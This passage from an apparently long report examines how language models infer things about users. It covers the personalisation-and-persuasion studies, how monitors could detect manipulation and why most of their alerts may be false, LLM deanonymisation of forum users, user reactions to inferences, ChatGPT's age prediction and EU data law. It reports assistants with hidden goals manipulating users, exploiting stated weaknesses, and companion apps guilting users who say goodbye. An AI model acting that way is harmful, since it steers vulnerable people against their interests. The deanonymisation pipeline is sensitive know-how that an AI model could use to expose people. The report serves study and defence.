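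The customers stated their weaknesses explicitly, so the study measures how readily models exploit a weakness rather than how well they infer one. It also measures only what the assistants wrote. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested how assistants with hidden objectives affected people making financial and emotional decisions. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and participants still rated the assistants as helpful.

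### How much does knowing a person add?

Manipulation that exploits personal weaknesses is more worrying if knowing about a person makes a model much more persuasive. The two best-known studies seem to have conflicting results on whether it does.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated US political and social issues for about ten minutes, each arguing an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the increase was 21.9% and not statistically significant.

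The ratio of these two results gives the effect of the personal details, a 49% increase in the odds (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The original article called this difference significant, but in September 2026 an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personal details might have added nothing or more than doubled the odds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still presents 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

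*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The test measured how much a conversation changed people's agreement, on a 100-point scale.

| Change to the model | Effect before the change | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 8.5 points | 0.43 | 5% |
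| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 points | 1.59 | 15% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.29 | 27% |
| Choosing the replies a trained scorer rates most persuasive (open models) | 7.3 points | 2.32 | 32% |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of their three personalisation methods increased persuasion by more than one point. The most persuasive prompt, which told the model to argue with information, also made one version of GPT-4o less accurate: 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

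The results may not conflict, because the corrected interval in the debate study includes very small effects. If they do, a lack of personal data in the larger study is unlikely to be the cause, because its models received each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and two of the three methods also used nine demographic and political details.

The format is a more likely cause. Salvi and colleagues' participants defended an assigned side, so their arguments might reveal little about their own views, and a survey could give GPT-4 new information. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants discussed their real opinions for seven turns on average. A model without the survey data could learn a lot from those turns, so the comparison measures what a survey adds to the latent user model, not what the latent user model contributes.

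The kind of information may matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, in studies with a total of 1,788 participants. Such profiles are closer than age or employment status to the weaknesses a manipulator would look for.

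As in the audits of recognised users, a small average may hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of users by 20 points and nobody else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that their data look like this, but Williams and colleagues' training gives a reason to look for this pattern.

Newer work leaves open whether knowing the listener makes AI more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, but it tested overall persuasive ability rather than the effect of knowing the listener. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies on both sides.

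### What a monitor would look for

Showing that a model manipulates a user through an inferred weakness requires evidence that it inferred the weakness, that it changed its behaviour because of that inference, and that the change benefits the system or its operator.

Inferring that a user is vulnerable is not in itself evidence of manipulation. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, and a model that failed to notice them would be a worse assistant. A change in the model's behaviour isn't enough either, since a good reply to someone in distress might be gentler or suggest a doctor. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.4 mini had instructions to sell seat selection but advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it, so the customer's weakness changed the answer in the customer's favour.

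A monitor could test whether the behaviour depends on the inference by rerunning the conversation without the cue, or by steering the inferred vulnerability with the usual controls. It should update its reading at each turn rather than label a user "gullible" once, because *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility varies with framing and context. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) took a first step by using linear probes to track personality traits and signs of persuasion through a conversation. Nobody appears to have combined such readings with a test of who benefits.

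The benefit could be a sale, a longer conversation or, for a model trained on ratings, the user's approval, and it is hard to establish from outside. Jiang and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell whether a sales push came from an operator's goal or from the model's own preference. When the operator told the assistant to hide the goal, the classifiers ranked a goal-driven push above a spontaneous one only 53% to 61% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training the classifiers on several styles of instruction raised this to 84% for the closed models. The researchers also suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals so that an auditor could look them up.

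Separating exploitative pushes from ordinary selling was easier. The best classifier got 83% right when it had both the customer's message and the reply. But with the open models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those aimed at other customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting a customer and pressuring them can involve much the same words.

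Counting manipulative phrases would be a poor substitute for the three-part test. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally on the policy questions where the tactics were counted. In a study with 1,035 participants, Shen and colleagues likewise found no correlation between the tactics that existing detection methods flagged and how much people's beliefs changed.

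The three-part test misses manipulation that doesn't rely on an inferred weakness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies that six companion apps gave to users who were saying goodbye. It describes tactics such as implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, which an app could use on every user.

### Why most alerts may be wrong

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1% of conversations are manipulative, and that a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations it raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones:

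P(manipulative | alert) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

| Manipulative conversations | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |

Catching every case would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about half. The false alarms would probably be spread unevenly, because a monitor that reacts mainly to inferred distress would flag many conversations in which the model was being kind to someone in trouble. If a developer then trained the model to avoid alerts, the model might learn to ignore distress. Anyone reviewing the alerts would also be handling a list of people's weak points.

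A second check could remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the developer reruns all 585 flagged conversations with the vulnerability removed, and this confirms 80% of the manipulative ones and 10% of the others. That leaves 72 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so 59% are correct. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

An auditor may also learn more from an operator's alert rate than from single conversations. The original monitor would flag 5.85% of conversations if an operator's assistant manipulated 1% of its users, and 9.25% if it manipulated 5%. That difference is easy to detect over thousands of conversations, even though most individual alerts are false. The comparison is fair only if the operators serve similar people, because a debt advice service would have more distressed users than a shoe shop, and probably more false alarms.

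## Privacy of inferred personal information

A record of someone's weaknesses is sensitive even if no model exploits them. Many other inferences are sensitive too, because people choose what to tell a chat model without knowing what it can infer from their words.

Suppose an employee called Alice asks a chat model to help her write an email requesting sick leave. The model could infer how senior she is, how she gets on with her manager and what health problem she might have. Kyzyl Monteiro and colleagues use this example in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* to distinguish an inference from a disclosure. Alice chose to mention the sick leave but not the rest, and she may not know that the model has inferred it. If the model wrongly infers that she has a long-term illness and she never sees that inference, she can't correct it.

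Telling people to share less only partly solves the problem. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that users have trouble predicting what a model can infer from a text and rewriting the text to prevent the inference. Alice could leave out her name and employer, but she has to mention sick leave to get help requesting it.

### What a model can work out from text

*Position* (2025) credits Robin Staab and colleagues with showing in 2023 that language models can derive a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that contains no direct identifiers. A skilled investigator could often use the same clues, but a model does it far more cheaply. *Position* also found that only 5.8% of the published research it reviewed dealt with such indirect inference, and that much of that work concerned methods older than today's language models.

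*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker's aim. For a user with true attributes *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt to maximise

E[ Σⱼ 1( *ŷ*ⱼ = *y*ⱼ ) ]

where *ŷ*ⱼ is the model's guess about attribute *j*, and 1(·) equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula measures danger by the number of correct guesses, so a wrong guess counts no more than a missing one. For the person concerned, a false inference about a pregnancy or a criminal record can do as much harm as a true one.

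People outside the conversation can also infer personal information from a user's outgoing messages. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this with an attacker model that is given only an outgoing message and makes up to three guesses about its writer. A guess counts only if it names the underlying attribute, not just a need for transport or a particular meal. The risk grows as assistants write to hotels, employers and shops on a user's behalf, because an assistant with access to the user's medical history may include a detail that the user would have left out.

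Age is one of the easier attributes to test. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 scripted experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. The simulated children wrote with spelling that suited their age. When they stated their age, birthday or school year, the chatbots estimated their age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When they gave only indirect clues, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the clues accumulated.

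All five companies barred children under 13, apart from supervised accounts on Gemini, but none of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some denied that the user was a child (their elicited belief) but answered with emojis and childish slang, as if talking to one (their revealed belief).

### From a profile to a name

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes three tasks: profiling an author's traits, deciding whether a given person wrote a text, and picking the most likely author from a set of candidates. The latent user model is mostly a profile, but a detailed enough profile can also identify the person.

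Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often a language model could identify people from their online posts. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

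These people were easier to find than most because they had not tried to hide. A second test used interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists about their work. Anthropic had published the transcripts with parts redacted. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the model apparently identified nine correctly, got two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. However, these transcripts are much more like chat logs than forum posts are.

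For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues had a model extract clues such as interests, demographics, accidental disclosures and writing style. They then searched for similar profiles and had a second model reason about the best candidates. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. Without the reasoning step, it linked 4.4%. The method matched only 2.8% of people across film communities on Reddit.

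These results show that removing names from a chat log gives much weaker protection than it used to. Style was only one of several clues, so it is unclear from these results whether people can be recognised from their prose alone.

### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to examine inferences from their own chat histories. The researchers built a tool called the Reflective Layer, which extracts facts from a person's messages ("woke up with a fever again") and uses them to propose conclusions ("possible ongoing health condition"). It scores each conclusion for confidence and sensitivity and links it to the supporting messages.

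The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, each participant chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One participant was missing an inference, so the group rated 215 in total, using five-point scales.

Participants were mostly curious rather than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0. But 14 of the 18 gave a comfort rating of 1 or 2 to at least one inference. Surprise mattered as much as intrusiveness:

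| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Least intrusive and least surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When the tool inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to tell from her chats.

Participants objected to some accurate inferences and some false ones. They rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of those 166 not useful for the system to have. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to store anything about family. One false inference came from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into a chat. The tool attributed details from the advertisement to the participant.

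Participants' comfort with the use of an inference depended most on who received it. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had agreed to deal with the AI company but not with the others. However, each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings don't separate the effects of the two. Participants were also more protective of inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

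Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let others expire when a task ended. Several wanted to approve each transfer to an outside company. A single opt-out switch can't provide all of this. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users a new inference with its evidence and letting them accept or reject it before the system reuses it. They acknowledge that constant requests for approval would be tiresome.

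The sample was small, young and used to AI, and people who dislike this kind of analysis may be less likely to upload their chat history for it. The inferences also came from the tool rather than from ChatGPT. The study therefore shows how people react to plausible inferences, but not how they would react to the inferences that affect the answers ChatGPT gives them.

### What chat products store and show

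Chat products already let users see some of the information the products store. ChatGPT, for example, lets users read and delete its saved memories, which are short summaries that a language model extracts from earlier conversations. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish such a memory, like "asked for help with a sick-leave email", from an inference, like "may have a chronic illness". In practice, a summary can become an inference, because a model has to decide what a conversation was about in order to condense it.

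A chat model can still make assumptions about a user when its memory page is empty, because it builds its latent user model afresh whenever it processes a conversation. Deleting a saved summary removes some of the evidence, but the model can still draw the same conclusion from the user's next message.

Deletion can also conflict with a user's safety. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. A tester with a 13-year-old's account reported not sleeping for three days and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* criticises this because, under OpenAI's own rules, the model should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. An adult who asked ChatGPT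 to forget something would probably expect it to do so.

Default settings matter because few people change them. On the teenage accounts that Common Sense Media created, memory and personalised advertising were on by default. OpenAI promises on its help pages that teenagers will see no advertisements, but the group found no such commitment in the company's legal documents. The promise also depends on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers.

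### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would predict whether each account belonged to someone under 18. The signals used for the prediction included the age of the account, the times of day when its owner was active, patterns of use and the age the user had stated. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, current in late November 2026, also lists the general topics a user discusses. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at registration, and it can change over time.

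The consequences of inferring users' ages grew in August 2026, when OpenAI began moving every account it predicted to be under 18 into a separate teenage version of ChatGPT (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version limits violent and sexual content, and OpenAI instructs the model not to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

The system acts on an uncertain belief about the user, much as a POMDP dialogue system did. OpenAI says that when it is not confident about someone's age, it applies the safer teenage settings. If *p* is the probability that the user is a minor, a system that weighs only the costs of the two errors should apply the restrictions when

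*p* > *c*ₐ / (*c*ₐ + *c*ₘ)

where *c*ₐ is the cost of restricting an adult and *c*ₘ is the cost of treating a minor as an adult. If the second error is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. Nine in ten of the people exactly at that threshold would be adults, so complaints from adults are to be expected even if the probabilities are well calibrated. OpenAI has not said what threshold it uses.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adult subscribers who were placed in the teenage version, but it gives no error rate. Adults can leave that version by verifying their age with an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

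OpenAI's age prediction is one of the few cases where a chat product shows users an inference about them and lets them correct it. The settings page gives only the category, not the probability or the evidence. An adult misclassified as a minor also has to disclose more to correct the inference than OpenAI needed to make it. One user quoted by TechRadar called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies".

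Mistaking a minor for an adult is harder to notice than the reverse, because a teenager with an adult's access has little reason to report it. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. When the teenage version of ChatGPT launched, Common Sense Media wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well the company detected teenagers who gave a false age.

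Common Sense Media then tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched any of the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13, although some of its replies correctly mentioned that age.

The chat model had the information, but the system that sets the restrictions didn't act on it. A monitor that read "13" from the chat model's activations would have correctly identified the model's belief, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the protections for that age were on. Seven days may be too short a test for a predictor that relies partly on long-term patterns, so the result doesn't give an error rate for established accounts. Still, an explicit statement of age is about the strongest evidence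 of age a conversation can contain.

### How EU law treats inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The person need not have supplied it. In the 2017 Nowak case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments can count. In 2014 it had ruled that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A stored conclusion that a user is ill seems closer to the examiner's comments.

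The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The main ruling on inferring such information is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even if it isn't stated explicitly.

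The Court held that the extra protection covers data that can reveal sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction". According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, an organisation that handles such data therefore needs a legal basis under Article 9 of the GDPR as well as the ordinary one under Article 6. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that this protection applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

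*A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, raises the question of how far this reasoning extends. Language models make the question more pressing because they can infer sensitive information from very little evidence. For example, Neplenbroek and colleagues' probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" for nearly every user who mentioned stereotypically Asian items. Extra protection could apply to any text that allows such an inference, which would include most chat logs, or only to inferences that are actually made, in which case the law would depend on what happens inside the model. The 2022 ruling supports the broader reading, but it concerned names published on a website, and its application to chat logs is unsettled.

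People also have a right under the GDPR to get a copy of their personal data and to have inaccurate data corrected. Both rights are hard to apply to inferences. In Nowak, the Court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't correct a wrong exam answer, which accurately shows what they knew at the time. A monitor's record that "the model treats this user as a man" could likewise be accurate even if the user is a woman. She would want the model's assumption changed, but correcting the record wouldn't change it. Probabilities are also hard to correct, since learning that a user is 40 doesn't prove that an estimate of "20% likely to be under 18" was wrong.

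In September 2025, the CJEU ruled that data with the names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 sought to write a similar test into the GDPR. This approach would make little difference to the inferences a chat company stores about its account holders, because the company can identify them, but it could matter a great deal for an outside auditor who receives conversations without names. Whether a means of identification is reasonable depends on cost and technology, and almost anyone can afford a $4 search for someone's identity.

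### Whether an activation is personal data

It is unsettled whether a latent user model counts as personal data. Courts have dealt with recorded inferences, but a latent user model exists only as activations, which a company may discard as soon as the reply is finished.

There is a fairly good argument that a chat model's activations count as personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR covers using data as well as storing it, so data isn't exempt just because it is short-lived. Under the EU Court of Justice's Nowak judgment, information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The model computes the activations from a user's message in order to answer that user, and the activations determine the answer.

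One argument against treating a model's activations as personal information is that they are not a statement about the user. They combine anything the model has inferred about the user with much else, and nobody can read them without special tools. This argument weakens as the tools improve, because a company with a good decoder can turn activations into sentences. But current decoders often invent details, so a company could end up holding a sentence that is wrong about both the user and what the model inferred.

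Even if activations are personal data, a right to a copy of them would be nearly useless. LLaMa2Chat-13B has 40 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces

5,120 × 40 × 1,000 ≈ 205 million numbers

The GDPR requires companies to answer such requests intelligibly, and a list of these numbers would not be intelligible. Requiring companies to decode the numbers would force them to write down sensitive conclusions that had never existed in readable form. It seems more sensible to give people rights over inferences that a company stores or uses to make separate decisions, as with age prediction, and to regulate the effects of other inferences.

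### The privacy cost of a monitor

A monitor can create a lasting record of what a model infers about a user, even without a legal request. A model's guess that a user is gay may last only a few seconds in its activations, but once a monitor reads them, a log may contain "gay, 0.8" beside an account number. An employee or a hacker could then find that entry, or a court could order its disclosure. If the monitor is wrong, the log may list a trait that the model never inferred.

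The cheapest precaution is to avoid real users where possible. Audits with invented people, like those in the studies of recognised users and demographic cues, can find many differences in treatment without creating a record about anyone. They can't show which inferences a model makes about its actual users, and for that the main options leave different things behind:

| Approach | What remains | Main limitation |
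|---|---|---|
| Aggregate audit | Counts for large groups | Can't help one user correct a reading |
| On-device display | A reading on the user's own device | The developer can't see patterns |
| Short retention | Readings for hours or days | Little evidence for a later complaint |
| User-only access | Readings that only the user can open | Auditors depend on users who volunteer |

An aggregate audit can add deliberate errors so that no single entry is reliable. Suppose a monitor records whether the model has inferred that a user is ill, but reverses the answer at random a quarter of the time before storing it. If the true share is 10%, the log will show

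0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

An auditor who knows the reversal rate can estimate the share of users the monitor read as ill, which is 10% here. With 10,000 users, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 without the deliberate errors. If someone steals the log and finds "yes" beside Alice's name, the probability that the monitor read her as ill rises only from 10% to 25%. This protection requires the monitor to store only one answer per user, because five separately randomised "yes" entries would raise the probability to 96%.

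Even if inferences are displayed only on the user's device, the company's servers are usually involved, because the activations of most leading models exist only there. The company would have to compute the reading and send it to the user, or send the activations themselves, which are bulky and could help competitors copy the model. Only a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer avoids this. A display can also reveal inferences to anyone else who sees the screen. A teenager who shares a tablet with their parents might be safer if it never showed an inferred sexual orientation. Monteiro and colleagues also found that inferences from a shared account can be about the wrong person.

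Short retention suits many readings, since the participants in that study wanted inferences to expire when the task that produced them ended. But it leaves no record of slow or rare problems. If an operator's assistant starts pressing anxious customers to buy insurance, a customer may not realise it until the bill arrives, weeks after the readings have been deleted. Keeping randomised counts for longer than individual readings would preserve evidence of the pattern, though not of what happened to that customer.

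The study used user-only access. The inferences stayed in the web application during each session, and the researchers collected only those that participants chose to share. The same arrangement in a chat product would let users inspect the model's assumptions and send a reading to an auditor if something seemed wrong. It would protect people who look at the display and understand it, but do less for the vulnerable users whom a manipulative model might target.

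The most defensible design for a dashboard is probably for the company to compute a reading only when the user opens the display, show it only to that user, and delete it at the end of the session. Automatic warnings about manipulation require the monitor to run before the user suspects anything. The company could still discard every reading that doesn't trigger a warning, and store the warning without the weakness that prompted it. For example, "The assistant may be pressing you to buy this" would alert the user without recording that they are anxious or in debt.
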